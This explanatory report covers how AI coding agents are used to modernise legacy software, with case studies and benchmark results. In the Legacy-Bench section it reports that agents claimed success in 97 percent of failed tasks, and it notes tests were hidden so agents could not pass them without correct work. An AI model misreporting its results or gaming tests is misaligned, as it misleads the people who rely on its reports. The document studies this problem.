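# AI coding agents and the modernisation of legacy software: how general the opportunity is and what limits it

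## What is legacy software, and why has it been hard to replace?

Legacy software is software still in use that has become hard to change, because its platform is obsolete or knowledge of how it works has been lost. Banks, tax offices, factories and research laboratories all run some. Modernisation is any change meant to make such software easier to run, change or connect to other systems, from a version upgrade to a full redesign. Migration is the narrower task of moving a system to another language, version or platform while keeping its behaviour. Both have long been slow and expensive, and many owners have put them off for decades. Coding agents, which are language models that can read code, edit it and run programs, can now do part of the work.

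Age alone does not make software legacy, so a fifty-year-old program with a supported compiler, good tests and staff who understand it is not legacy. The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (August 2026 version) covers systems whose continued use creates "a persistent, unacceptable burden or risk" and which their owners can no longer support or secure effectively or economically. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a points system instead. In *Information Technology* (2025), GAO scored 69 federal systems on 16 attributes, including vendor support, security risk, running cost and age, and picked the 11 most in need of modernisation. Those 11 were 23 to 60 years old, yet three used no outdated programming language. GAO's 2019 list of ten included a system only about eight years old.

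### Four kinds of old system

COBOL, a language for business records that dates from 1959, runs mostly on mainframes, which are large central computers designed to process huge numbers of records without interruption. Atruvia, which supplies technology to more than 800 banks, handles nearly 100 billion transactions a year on eight mainframes, according to IBM's *Banking on mainframe-led digital transformation for financial services*. A typical COBOL program at a phone company does batch work, meaning it processes stored files on a schedule. Each night it reads the day's call records, prices them and writes out the bills. Transactional programs answer live requests one at a time. When a customer asks a cash machine for £50, the program has to check the balance, deduct the money and reply within seconds. Many mainframes do both kinds of work.

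A Visual Basic 6 application is more modest. It might be the stock and purchasing screens in a factory office, with the logic in the code behind each button. Microsoft released the language in 1998 and stopped supporting its development tools in 2008, but the programs still run on Windows. There are probably a great many of them. *Faculty Attitudes toward COBOL and its Place among Other Programming Languages* (Ruby, 2005), a survey of American business colleges, found that Visual Basic had already overtaken COBOL in their programming courses.

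In a laboratory, the old system may be a Fortran simulator that calculates, for example, how heat spreads through a reactor part. Good, up-to-date Fortran compilers still exist, but the physicist who chose the simulator's approximations is gone. The output is also hard to check, because just reordering the arithmetic can change the last digits of a correct answer.

The last kind is a Java 7 service, which answers requests from other programs over a network. Java 7 came out in 2011 and stopped receiving free public updates in 2015, and a service of that age often depends on third-party libraries that do not work with later versions of Java. Even so, it hardly looks old, because huge numbers of people know Java.

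### Why owners have waited

A business rule is a condition or calculation the organisation relies on, such as who must approve a purchase above a given sum. Many business rules exist only in the code. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecom system in which a special exemption for suspended accounts had been in force for fifteen years. A translation of the program compiled without errors but dropped the exemption. In a test program written for the paper to imitate such logic, suspended customers cannot place any order except one to disconnect the service, so without that exception they could not cancel.

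Finding these rules by reading code is hard, especially in old COBOL. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) explains that early versions of the language let any part of a program change any variable, and a GO TO statement could jump to arbitrary places. A programmer who replaces one routine therefore cannot be sure which others relied on it. Manuals rarely help. Polizeros' *COBOL still rules* (2017) reports that its writer, who converts 1990s database programs to Windows for a living, had never seen a programmer's guide for any of them.

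Replacing legacy software is also expensive. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent a reported US$750 million and five years moving its core software off COBOL and the mainframe. Even if a migration goes well, the owner ends up with what it had before. Chris Livesey of the COBOL vendor Micro Focus told Increment, "The best case is back to square one." His company makes money from customers who keep their COBOL, but his point is fair. Waiting also costs money. The US Office of Personnel Management expected its costs to rise by 10 to 15 percent a year as programmers retired.

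Vendors disagree about the main difficulty, which affects how much agents can help. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, argues in *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) that understanding old code used to cost more than rewriting it, and that agents remove much of that cost. IBM, which sells mainframes, replies that translation captures almost none of the real complexity, because a mainframe program depends on the databases, security controls and transaction managers beneath it. Both can be right about different systems, since IBM's objection applies strongly to the COBOL program but very little to the Java service.

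### What an owner can do

An owner who decides to act has roughly five choices. IBM's *What is COBOL modernization?* and Anthropic's guide cover most of them under various names.

| Choice | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap the system behind an interface | The old program and its platform | How other software reaches it |
| Move it unchanged to new hardware | The program's logic, faults included | The machine or cloud service underneath, and often the way the program reaches its data |
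| Upgrade its version | The language and most of the code | The compiler or runtime, the libraries, and any code that relied on discontinued features |
| Translate it | The behaviour, if the translation is right | The language, and usually the surrounding tools and platform |
| Redesign it | The purpose, and whichever business rules the owner still wants | The structure, the data layout, often the way people work |

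An organisation can also buy a commercial product if a suitable one exists, but it must then either change its rules to suit the product or customise the product.

Wrapping is quick and causes little disruption, so it suits a Fortran simulator that still gives good results but needs to take its inputs from a modern program. Wrapping and moving to new hardware both leave the old code as hard to change as before. The Java service needs an upgrade. The Visual Basic application is a candidate for translation, or for redesign if the factory's purchasing process has changed since 1998. For the COBOL billing program, an owner could justify any of the options except perhaps an upgrade, which would leave it in COBOL with the same shortage of programmers. Owners can also combine options, for example by wrapping the whole system first and then translating it piece by piece.

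### What a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. To bring the Java 7 service up to a current version, for example, the agent reads the build file and the source code, changes the version number and runs the compiler. If the compiler reports that a library no longer exists, the agent looks for a replacement, edits the code that called the old library and compiles again. Once the program compiles, the agent runs the tests, reads any failures and edits the code again. It stops when the tests pass, when it reaches a limit on time or cost, or when it needs a decision from a person. The software that supplies the model with tools, instructions and a place to run code is called the harness.

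The loop works well only if the agent can run the program to find out whether an edit succeeded. The Java service can run on any laptop, but the COBOL program may need a mainframe or an accurate emulation of one. Without that, the agent can only read the code and guess whether its edit is correct.

Integration is therefore important. Here it means putting agents to work inside an organisation's existing code, data and procedures. For the billing program, someone has to give the agent access to the source code, supply call records that do not expose real customers, and decide who approves its changes.

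### How much legacy software there is

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and GAO reports that agencies have typically spent about 80 percent of that on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share, roughly $80 billion a year, covers modern systems as well as legacy ones. The ten legacy systems on the 2019 list cost about $337 million a year in total, but they were only the worst cases. Annual federal spending on legacy software therefore lies somewhere between those two figures.

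The figures on progress are firmer. By February 2025, more than five years after GAO drew up its 2019 list, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems. GAO chose 11 systems in 2025, four of which its 2019 review had already identified as needing modernisation. One of those four, a 60-year-old Department of Defense system, is reportedly being modernised without a documented plan. Only three of the 11 had a plan with milestones, a description of the work and a decision on what happens to the old system. Seven of the 11 were running with known security vulnerabilities.

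Britain's position is similar. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025). The review estimates that legacy technology makes up 28 percent of IT estates, according to Government Transformation's *Government's digital deficit revealed*. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 cross-government digital strategies in 25 years, all of which aimed, among other things, to deal with legacy systems. The Police National Computer, which dates from 1974, was still in use after all of them. The Home Office began piloting its replacement in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Upgrading outdated legacy systems*.

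### The famous COBOL numbers

Two widely repeated figures about legacy software are less well supported than their popularity suggests: that COBOL handles 95 percent of ATM transactions, and that hundreds of billions of lines of it are in use.

Anthropic repeated the 95 percent figure in 2026 without a source. TechRadar's *The programming language that doesn’t want to die* credits it to Reuters, and Polizeros dates the Reuters report to April 2017. Longterm Wiki's *replacement costs exceed $80 billion globally* reproduces part of that report, including an estimate that $3 trillion of commerce flows through COBOL systems each day. IBM puts the daily sum at $3 billion, a thousandth of that, which is a reason to doubt that people copy these statistics accurately. A year after the Reuters report, Increment attributed the 95 percent to companies that maintain COBOL systems. Ruby had quoted a "95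 percent" in 2005 from an article published in 2000, but that was the share of all financial and insurance data that COBOL on mainframes processed.

The most detailed attempt to trace the 95 percent figure comes from Cobsolete, a blog by a determined critic of COBOL. It attributes the figure to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users by Datapro, a research firm that Gartner bought that year. On this account, the figure described only mainframe owners who handled card payments, and may have meant 19 banks out of 20. But the 19 banks are the blogger's guess, and no independent confirmation has turned up. Since nobody seems to have shown how anyone measured the 95 percent, no argument should rest on it.

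Estimates of how many lines of COBOL exist date back to before the millennium. Wilkinson's article from that time, *Remember COBOL?*, credited Gartner with a figure of 200 billion lines for the year 2000. Cobsolete maintains that Gartner estimated only the cost of fixing the Y2K date bug, at a dollar a line, and that others turned the dollars into lines of COBOL, but Wilkinson's article makes that hard to accept as it stands. In 2005 Ruby cited estimates from 180 billion to 2 trillion. At COBOL's fiftieth anniversary the programmer Jeff Atwood, in Coding Horror's *COBOL*, quoted 220 billion and wondered where all the programmers were. Micro Focus claimed 240 billion in 2013, out of a supposed 310 billion lines of code in all languages, and IBM now uses 250 billion.

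The highest recent figure, 800 billion lines, at least has a published method. Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022) describes 1,104 interviews and says that the client, Micro Focus, hoped to "own" the COBOL space with a new number. *How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) explains the calculation. The survey was open to anyone in the COBOL community, and respondents estimated how much code their organisations had in production. The researchers weighted the answers by how doubtful each respondent was, then by Micro Focus's estimates of the market, and arrived at a range of 775 to 850 billion lines. That range looks far too narrow for a method that depends on volunteers' guesses and a vendor's market data.

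Counts from named organisations allow a rough check on these totals. Bank of New York Mellon reported 343 million lines of COBOL in 2012, and the US Social Security Administration about 60 million in 2014. About 2,300 banks with as much COBOL as BNY Mellon would be needed to reach 800 billion lines, and about 730 to reach 250 billion. The lower total is plausible if thousands of smaller users make up the difference, but the higher one is doubtful. "Hundreds of billions" may well be the right order of magnitude, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure and does not cover Visual Basic, Fortran or old Java.

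### What "general-purpose" would mean

An agent that could modernise only COBOL would still be valuable. The larger claim is that coding agents are general-purpose, meaning that the same agent works across languages, tasks and industries with little custom preparation. Evaluators could test this by giving one model in one harness the billing program, the purchasing screens, the simulator and the Java service, and asking it to explain some of them, migrate others and add a feature to the rest. They would then record how often the results were correct and what someone had to build for each platform beforehand.

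The test proves nothing unless evaluators decide in advance what counts as preparation. A COBOL parser built for the agent, extra training on Fortran, and hand-written translation rules all count against generality. A login and a working compiler do not, because a newly hired programmer would need them too. If an agent with only these basics does about as well as a tool built for a particular platform, the claim of generality holds for that platform. Ahmed and Galib made a small comparison of this sort between a custom four-agent pipeline and a single prompt. The pipeline helped a weaker model, while stronger models did better with the single prompt. However, the eight test programs were synthetic, and the longest was 310 lines.

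## How does a coding agent rewrite an old system?

Teams that use coding agents for migration mostly follow the same sequence. They map the system, write down what it does, build a way to compare old and new outputs, and then translate the code piece by piece, correcting each piece until its output matches the old code's.

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes how the French AI company moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program is a reservoir simulator, which calculates how fluids behave in underground rock. It had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments. The 40,000 lines came from a codebase of about 300,000, and the method relied on self-contained code that agents could run. Mistral sells this service, so its account is partly an advertisement, but the company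 admits that its first two ways of organising the translation fell short.

### Mapping the files and the data

The agent first reads the source code and the scripts that start the programs, then produces an inventory of the system's files and a diagram of how they depend on one another. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) uses a COBOL investment system as its example and starts with one daily reporting job. The agent lists the programs in that job, the record layouts they share, the scripts that run them in order, and the files or tables they read and write. Engineers then correct the list, because the code does not show which jobs still run in production, who owns them or what service the organisation has promised.

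A simple script can often map a program's dependencies more reliably than a language model. Mistral wrote a parser that turned the Fortran code into a single tree, with each routine above the routines it calls. Anthropic recommends in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (2026) that the agent write and run a script to extract the dependencies. Without a map, an agent may translate a routine before the ones it relies on, or a team may split files that have to change together between two agents.

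A map of calls misses any link that runs through shared data, so the agent also has to trace where each important value goes. Fortran 77 routines exchange values through COMMON blocks, areas of memory open to the whole program. One routine can write a pressure there and another can read it without either calling the other. Variable names help little in tracing these values, because the language limits them to six characters and a misspelled name silently creates a new variable.

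COBOL has the same problem between programs. In *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026), Cognition, which sells the Devin coding agent, gives the example of a tax number that one program calls CUST-TAX-NUM and another calls WS-FIELD-01. Only its position in the record connects the two names. If an agent misidentifies such a value once, every later change that relies on that identification is wrong.

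Itaú Unibanco, a Brazilian bank, had to trace a value like this when the government changed corporate tax IDs from numeric to alphanumeric. The bank's COBOL experts did the difficult tracing themselves, using mainframe tools to follow the data while the programs ran, and found about 20 variations of the field. The coding agent Devin then made the repetitive edits to hundreds of programs, following instructions the experts had written.

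### Writing down the business rules

Next the agent turns what it has read into a specification that people can check. For the phone company's billing program, one entry might state which customers get a discount, under what condition, how large the discount is, and the file and line where the rule appears.

*From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-agent system for this step at Cognizant, an IT services company. Conventional pattern-matching software finds the conditions, validation checks and thresholds in the code, and the model puts each one into plain English. An agent must find two independent sources, such as the code and a test, before it accepts a finding. If a document and a test disagree, the system follows the test. If the evidence cannot settle a conflict, the system sends a person one specific question. Agrawal and colleagues argue that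 a whole component would not fit in a single prompt, and that a model asked to process one that way fills the gaps "with plausible invention".

The system produced a requirements document for one service in under nine minutes, at an average model cost of $0.07. Agrawal and colleagues estimated that the same work would take 117 person-hours by hand, but they based this on code size and industry benchmarks and didn't time anyone. The nine minutes also exclude human review. Giving tests priority over documents doesn't help an owner who has no tests.

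Mistral had none, so its agents worked from the code and the PDFs. More than a hundred agents described the routines, working up from the bottom of the call tree so that each agent could read about the routines its own routine called. Each agent submitted its description as a proposed change to the original code repository. A separate reviewer agent checked these proposals on a schedule and ordered corrections. Mistral counts the resulting documentation, stored next to the code, among the project's largest side benefits.

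A long specification is hard to review. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reports a suggestion from a private industry retreat that the model check the specification by interviewing an expert.

Without a specification, the agent has to notice every rule while writing the new code. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested something close to this in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rewrite in C# 12 features of a Visual Basic 6 system for running shopping malls, each in a single pass with no human feedback. It did well on simple features but badly on complex ones. Some of the rules it missed were scattered through the code behind the old system's forms. It wrote others in C# but never connected them to the rest of the program. The study had no comparison group with a specification, so its results don't establish that one would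 have prevented these faults, but a reviewer could have checked the new code against a list of rules.

### Comparing old and new outputs

The team also needs a way to check whether a translation is correct, preferably in place before translation starts. In a migration, the old program usually serves as the test oracle, which is the source of the correct outputs. In differential testing, the team runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs.

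Mistral built its comparison tool before its agents began translating. It added routines that save the state of the Fortran program at chosen points, a test framework that loads those states into the C++ version, and instructions for agents on using both correctly. In one run, the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, which became the reference value for testing the C++ module. Mistral calls the tool a parity harness, but it is unrelated to the harness around a model.

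The client's reservoir engineers chose which intermediate values to compare. These values are especially useful to an agent because a mismatch at one checkpoint limits the search for the fault to the code that ran after the last match. If the agent could compare only the final results, the fault could be anywhere in 40,000 lines. Because the C++ version can start from a saved Fortran state, an agent can also test one module before anyone has translated the modules that feed it.

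The comparison can be faulty too, so Anthropic recommends running it first on the original program, which should pass, and then on a deliberately broken copy, which should fail. If the old system has tests, the team has to work out which ones can be reused, because some call internal functions that will not exist in the new version.

A team without tests can start by comparing the old and new versions on a few realistic scenarios. Mike Krieger of Anthropic did this when he moved a Python codebase to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, using a script that ran seven scenarios through both versions. Once the outputs matched on all seven, Claude designed its own end-to-end tests and ran them over four nights, finding small faults that the scenarios had missed.

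When an agent cannot run the old program, as with COBOL that needs a mainframe, it can check its rewrite against recorded results instead. A car manufacturer gave Devin the inputs and outputs of a 25,000-line customs workflow, and the agent revised a Python version until its outputs matched. Cognition says this method works for batch jobs because they take structured inputs and have predictable outputs. In April 2026 it judged that agents could not yet migrate live transactional systems on their own.

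Without a comparison with the old system, the agent has little evidence that the new code is correct except that it compiles. That evidence is weak, because the telecom translation that dropped the exemption for suspended accounts also compiled.

### Dividing and translating the code

The team now divides the system into parts small enough for one agent to handle, usually by following the dependency map. For each part, the agent reads the old code and its documentation and writes the new version. Mistral tried three ways of organising this work.

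At first it gave each Fortran routine to a separate agent and let the agents work on their own for a week. The new program worked, but the agents had turned each COMMON block into a global C++ structure and kept the old GO TO jumps, so the operator would have had C++ about as hard to change as the Fortran.

Some practitioners would accept that as a first stage. One person at Fowler's retreat, who does a lot of this work, believed that a migration should now always begin by moving the system as it is, because agents have made that step take little effort and later changes are easier in the new environment. Fowler's colleagues had long opposed such copying, arguing that old systems are full of features nobody uses.

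Mistral wanted restructured code straight away. One of its examples is a Fortran routine that estimates gas density by taking a value from a table and adjusting it for the difference in pressure. The routine loops over every cell in the simulated reservoir and writes the answers into shared memory. In the restructured C++, a function receives the gas properties and one pressure and returns one density, and the loop moves to the code that calls it. This is easier to read and test, but a reviewer can no longer check the two versions line by line, so the numerical comparison matters even more.

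For its second attempt, Mistral assigned four agents to each module: a planner, a coder, a tester and a code quality reviewer. The code was much better, but sometimes the agents hit a bug, tried a few fixes and stalled, with nobody there to help. Mistral finally settled on having a person run a coder, a tester and a reviewer agent on one module at a time and step in when they get stuck.

Agents working in parallel also need shared translation rules, or they will translate the same construct in different ways. The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust shows how a team can test such rules with little effort. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. Bun dates only from 2021 and is hardly legacy software, but it had 535,496 lines of Zig, more than many old systems have.

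Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. One agent followed the guide, another translated the files as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third used the differences between the two versions to write new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems before they could spread to every file. Anthropic advises discarding trial translations, since their only purpose is to improve the rules.

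Agents can interfere with each other even with good rules. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that two minutes into the main run, the agents rewriting Bun began shelving and discarding one another's edits. Sumner had to ban the commands responsible and divide 64 agents among four separate copies of the code.

### Compiling, running and repairing

After the Bun agents had translated every file, nothing compiled. Sorting out circular dependencies between the files then revealed about 16,000 errors. In about 12 hours, a script grouped the errors by file, agents fixed them, and other agents reviewed the fixes. The agents then ran the program to find crashes and the test suite to find wrong results. Each stage produced a new list of specific faults to fix. A team that skipped the compiler or the trial runs would find the same faults later, mixed up with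 errors in the business logic and much harder to identify.

Teams differ on how early to compile. Krieger's agents ran the TypeScript compiler after each piece of work because it took seconds, but the Rust compiler took minutes, so Sumner banned it until the translation was finished.

When the old and new code produce different outputs, OpenAI suggests giving the agent both versions and the failing test, then asking it to explain the difference and propose the smallest change that removes it. If the same fault appears in many files, Anthropic advises changing the translation rule and regenerating those files, which also stops the fault from returning in the next batch.

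The Bun port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. It passed all of the existing tests before Sumner merged it into the main code. Nineteen regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) appeared afterwards, and the team has since fixed them.

### What people review

People have to judge whether the comparison covers enough. In Anthropic's guide to COBOL, they decide whether the agent's tests are sufficient and which business scenarios an expert should check by hand. They also set the speed the new system has to reach. A test that compares old and new outputs cannot show whether the organisation still wants the old behaviour.

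Not every reviewer needs to know the old language. GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding tools, describes how Julia Kordick of Microsoft modernises COBOL systems without having learned COBOL. Kordick designs the agents' workflow and relies on COBOL experts for knowledge of the old system. Those experts also have to check the agents' analysis, because a fluent but wrong description of a rule would mislead someone who cannot read the source code.

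Mistral draws three lessons from its project: establish numerical agreement first, organise the documentation before migrating, and balance the agents' autonomy with human review. The right balance depends on the tests. Anthropic advises people to spend their time on the translation rules and the trial run, and then to look for patterns of failure instead of reading each fix. That suited Bun, which had a large test suite and a creator who knew the code well. Gergely considers both necessary for a port of this kind. Legacy software often has neither, which is a good reason to have a person work with the agents on each module, as Mistral did.

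### AgentModernize

AgentModernize, a research system that Ahmed and Galib introduced in May 2026, assigns each main stage of the rewrite to a separate agent. The first agent reads the code, configuration files and database layouts and lists the business rules, with a location and a confidence rating for each. A second agent turns the list into a behavioural specification graph. A third writes a Python service from the graph, and a fourth tests the service and sends failures back for correction, up to three times.

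The graph is a flow chart with conditions attached. Each node is one operation, such as validating an order, and lists its inputs, outputs, business rules and error handling. It also lists preconditions, which must hold before the operation runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. Labels on the links between nodes show whether the next operation always follows, follows only under some condition, can run at the same time or handles an error. The graph also contains invariants, which must hold throughout the workflow. One might require an order's total to equal the sum of its items. The telecom exemption could appear as a precondition that either the account is not suspended or the order is a disconnection. A person can correct that precondition before an agent writes code from it.

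Ahmed and Galib tested the system on their eight synthetic programs, which contained 106 business rules. The code only implied 42 of them. They generated tests from the full list of rules and hid the tests from the agents. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the graphs captured 92.3 percent of the rules, but the agents often failed to turn them into working code. The finished programs passed only 23.0 percent of the tests on average, compared with 12.4 percent for programs produced with a single prompt.

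The feedback loop made no difference to the average pass rate, which was 23.8 percent without it, but it greatly changed the results for individual programs. In a program that handled contract renewals, feedback raised the share of tests passed from zero to 53.3 percent by correcting small pricing errors. In a program for billing disputes, the share fell from 75.8 to 12.1 percent because repairing two rules broke seven others. Ahmed and Galib propose keeping the best version so far instead of always using the latest.

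These scores are a poor guide to current coding agents. The model was weak, the programs were short, and five of the 32 combinations of method and program scored zero because the output would not run. Some of it, for instance, was prose instead of code. An agent that runs its own work would normally notice that. A more lasting concern is that the fourth agent takes its expected answers from the graph and never runs the old program. If the first agent misreads a rule, the mistake goes into both the new code and the test, so the test passes. Mistral's comparison with the running Fortran would catch such a mistake if a test case exercised the rule.

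### Why a compiler is a favourable case

A much-repeated story about speed also came from the retreat that Fowler attended in May 2026. One group had written a 70,000-line clone of the GNU COBOL compiler in Rust in three days. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run, so the group had rebuilt a tool for COBOL programmers and had not moved any company's COBOL to Rust. Mechanical Orchard, a company that modernises legacy systems, hosted the retreat under a rule that let Fowler repeat the story but not name the group, so there is no code or test data that anyone could check.

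Fowler calls good regression tests extremely valuable for such work, but did not know how good this compiler's tests were. The project, which now spells its name GnuCOBOL, reports that the compiler passes more than 9,740 tests from a suite by NIST, the US standards institute, and over 1,000 internal checks. Fowler does not report whether the group used these tests or how many of them the clone passes.

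Even without those tests, a compiler would suit an agent well. It takes a text file and produces a program or an error message, and it does not depend on a live database or past customer activity. The old compiler runs on an ordinary computer, so an agent can write a new COBOL program, put it through both compilers and compare the results, as often as needed. Published standards also define what most COBOL statements should do.

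Other ports of language tools have gone well for similar reasons. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who ported part of a JavaScript engine, about 25,000 lines, from C++ to Rust in two weeks. The developer directed Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts and required the new version's output to match the old version's byte for byte. That part of the engine was also fairly self-contained and had extensive tests from JavaScript's standard suite.

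The factory's purchasing screens are much harder to rewrite. Their behaviour depends on the orders already in the database and on who has logged in, and nobody has published thousands of sample purchases with the correct outcome for each. Agents rebuilt a compiler in three days, but the factory's owner should not expect the same speed here, even if the purchasing system has fewer lines of code.

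## How accurate are the rewrites?

Coding agents can now reproduce most of a program's behaviour in another language, but seldom all of it. Researchers and companies published five useful sets of measurements in 2026, and the scores rose steeply over the year. Part of that rise came from better models and part from changes in the tests, so it matters what each score measures.

Most of these measurements are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way so that people can compare models. The mark is usually a pass rate, which can mean either the average share of tests that a submission passes or the share of tasks on which a submission passes every test. If an agent rewrites ten programs and each new version passes 95 of its 100 tests, its pass rate is 95 percent by the first definition and zero by the second. A phone company that wants to switch off its old billing program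 needs a replacement that passes every test, because the failed 5 percent might cover the charges for calls abroad.

### Large programs and small ones

The earliest of the five, *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, February 2026), gave agents 21 open-source programs to translate in full, for example from C to Go or from C++ to Rust. The agent received the complete source code, an empty folder, and the commands that would build and run the result. It could organise the new code in any way, and had up to four hours and no human help.

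Li and colleagues tested the rewrites only by checking their output for a given input. All 21 programs either take typed commands and print text or answer network requests in a standard format, so the same test can run on the old and new versions whatever language they use. The team converted each project's own tests into this form and discarded any that relied on the program's internals, which left 11,616 tests. A project could enter the benchmark only if the original program passed all of its tests. The tests were hidden from the agent while it worked, because an agent that can read them may write code that passes them without rewriting the program correctly.

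Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did best, passing 48.2 percent of tests on average. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 passed 30.4 percent. OpenCode, an open-source agent, passed 42.0 percent with Opus 4.5 and 43.0 percent with GPT-5.2. Yet nearly all the rewrites compiled, and three of the four combinations of agent and model produced code that built for all 21 projects.

Averaged over the four combinations, the pass rate fell from 91.3 percent on projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3 percent on those above 50,000. The 91.3 percent comes from only three projects, with 89 tests between them: a 14-line demonstration service, a 762-line task manager and a 2,500-line calculator for converting bytes. Few of the legacy systems that worry their owners are that small. The 15.3 percent deserves more weight because it comes from 11 projects of roughly 55,000 to 211,000 lines, with nearly 9,000 tests.

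Size may not be the only cause of the fall. The agents stopped on average after 16 to 39 minutes of their four hours, depending on the combination. That seems too little time to translate 150,000 lines carefully. An agent that stops early will do worst on the largest programs even if it can interpret their code correctly.

These scores are dated, since Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are several versions old. A later port of Bun, at more than half a million lines, passed all of Bun's existing tests. The agents had a person directing them and could see the tests, so this result doesn't contradict the benchmark, but it does show that size alone doesn't have to prevent a rewrite. The benchmark also contains no legacy software in the strict sense, because every project was actively maintained and none was in COBOL, Fortran or Visual Basic.

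### Errors that give no signal

Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, tested AI coding in older languages in April. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) describes a benchmark of hundreds of tasks, 46 percent in COBOL and 32 percent in Java 7. The rest use BASIC, Fortran, assembly language and an early standard version of C. Some tasks are migrations, while others involve fixing a bug or writing something new. Hidden tests again decide the result, but here the score is the share of tasks solved, with no credit for partial solutions.

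The 12 combinations of model and agent solved between 16.9 and 42.5 percent of the tasks. The same models scored above 70 percent on well-known benchmarks of modern code. GPT-5.3-Codex came first overall and on COBOL, where it solved 34.8 percent of the tasks. Opus 4.6 equalled it on Java 7, at 54.2 percent, but solved only 18.1 percent of the COBOL tasks. Forty-four tasks, 31 of them in COBOL, were not solved by any model.

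Tchourakov and colleagues attribute the gap to the feedback an agent gets when it makes a mistake. A faulty Java program often stops and prints the line where it failed, which helps the agent find the error. A faulty COBOL program usually keeps running. In one payroll task, an agent's program calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made every total that depended on it wrong. The agent did not fix the error, because the program compiled, ran and printed a plausible payroll. The program passed 24 of its 29 hidden tests.

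In 97 percent of failures, the agent reported that it had solved the task, so its report is little help in judging whether the work is correct. The best combination solved 42.5 percent of tasks. If it always reported success when it was right and did so 97 percent of the time when it was wrong, a report of success would raise the chance that the work was correct only from 42.5 percent to about 43 percent.

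Most of the failed rewrites were nearly correct. The most common failure was a single wrong calculation in otherwise good code, as in the payroll example. Almost as often, the agent handled the usual cases but missed rarer ones. One program, for example, converted only five of the seven special character codes it should have recognised. Other programs calculated the right values but printed them in the wrong format. This matters because old systems exchange files in which every field has a fixed position and width. If one field is a byte short, the program that reads the file will misread everything after that field or reject the record.

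Migration was the hardest kind of work. Agents fixed bugs about twice as reliably as they wrote new code, and wrote new code about twice as reliably as they migrated old programs. Tchourakov and colleagues argue that the difficulty of a migration depends on the target language, not the source. They point to Fortran, where the best models succeeded on 67 percent of migrations to C++. They attribute this to agents being good at C++ and able to check their own output in it. But agents rarely managed to move COBOL to C++, so the source language must matter too, or perhaps the packed numbers and fixed-width files that come with COBOL. Fortran makes up only 5 percent of the benchmark, so the 67 percent can't be based on many tasks.

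Tchourakov and colleagues write that agents' ability to fix or write COBOL is near zero, but one model solved a third of the COBOL tasks. The programs ran under GnuCOBOL on ordinary computers, with only an approximation of the mainframe's databases and transaction managers, and each agent had one attempt. The agents would probably have done worse on a real mainframe, working through a restricted terminal. Newer models have done far better on COBOL, though on different programs.

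### What agents leave out

A benchmark score measures how often translations fail, but an owner also needs to know how they fail. The best evidence comes from the study of the shopping-mall system, in which Alves and colleagues had Claude Code rewrite 12 Visual Basic 6 features in C#. They ran the migrations in April with Opus 4.6 and published the study in August.

The lead author maintains the old system for a living. Before the migrations, he listed 331 instructions in its code: 160 rules, such as checks and calculations, and 171 database operations. Afterwards he looked for each rule in the C#, ran the old and new versions, and compared what they had stored. A rule counted as preserved if the new version rejected the same inputs and made the same calculations, and a database operation did if it put the same values in the same tables. Together these two measures come close to functional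 equivalence, which means that a new program gives the same outputs and stored data as the old one for the same inputs. A second engineer judged the 160 rules separately and agreed with him on 149 of them.

| Complexity of feature | Features | Rules that survived | Database operations that survived | Overall equivalence | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 83% | 100% | 92% | $1.66 |
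| Medium | 4 | 85% | 77% | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 42% | 51% | 47% | $10.23 |

The simple features were mostly screens for keeping lists, such as the colours or brands of items the mall can buy. The two complex ones calculated each shop's water and energy use and handled purchase requests. Together, the 12 migrations took about an hour and cost $50.

The agent failed to carry over 100 of the 331 instructions correctly. It wrote incorrect code for six and left something out in the other 94. Of those 94, 42 belonged to supporting functions, such as importing data or producing reports, which the agent never attempted. The rest were 22 individual database operations, 20 individual rules and 10 connections to other parts of the system. The agent had the old code for everything it left out in its folder.

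Omissions are harder for reviewers to spot than wrong calculations, because the new code can look sensible without the missing part. In the feature for mobile devices, for instance, the old program checked whether a record existed before updating it or creating a new one. The agent left out that check, so the new program created a duplicate every time.

Of everything in the five measurements, the purchase requests are the most like the factory's purchasing screens. When a request needs approval, the old program can e-mail the people authorised to approve it, and it holds the request until they act. The new program saves every request as open and e-mails nobody, so the approval step is gone. Of this feature's 72 instructions, 44 percent survived the rewrite. The new version would probably have looked fine in a demonstration, because a user could fill in the form and save it.

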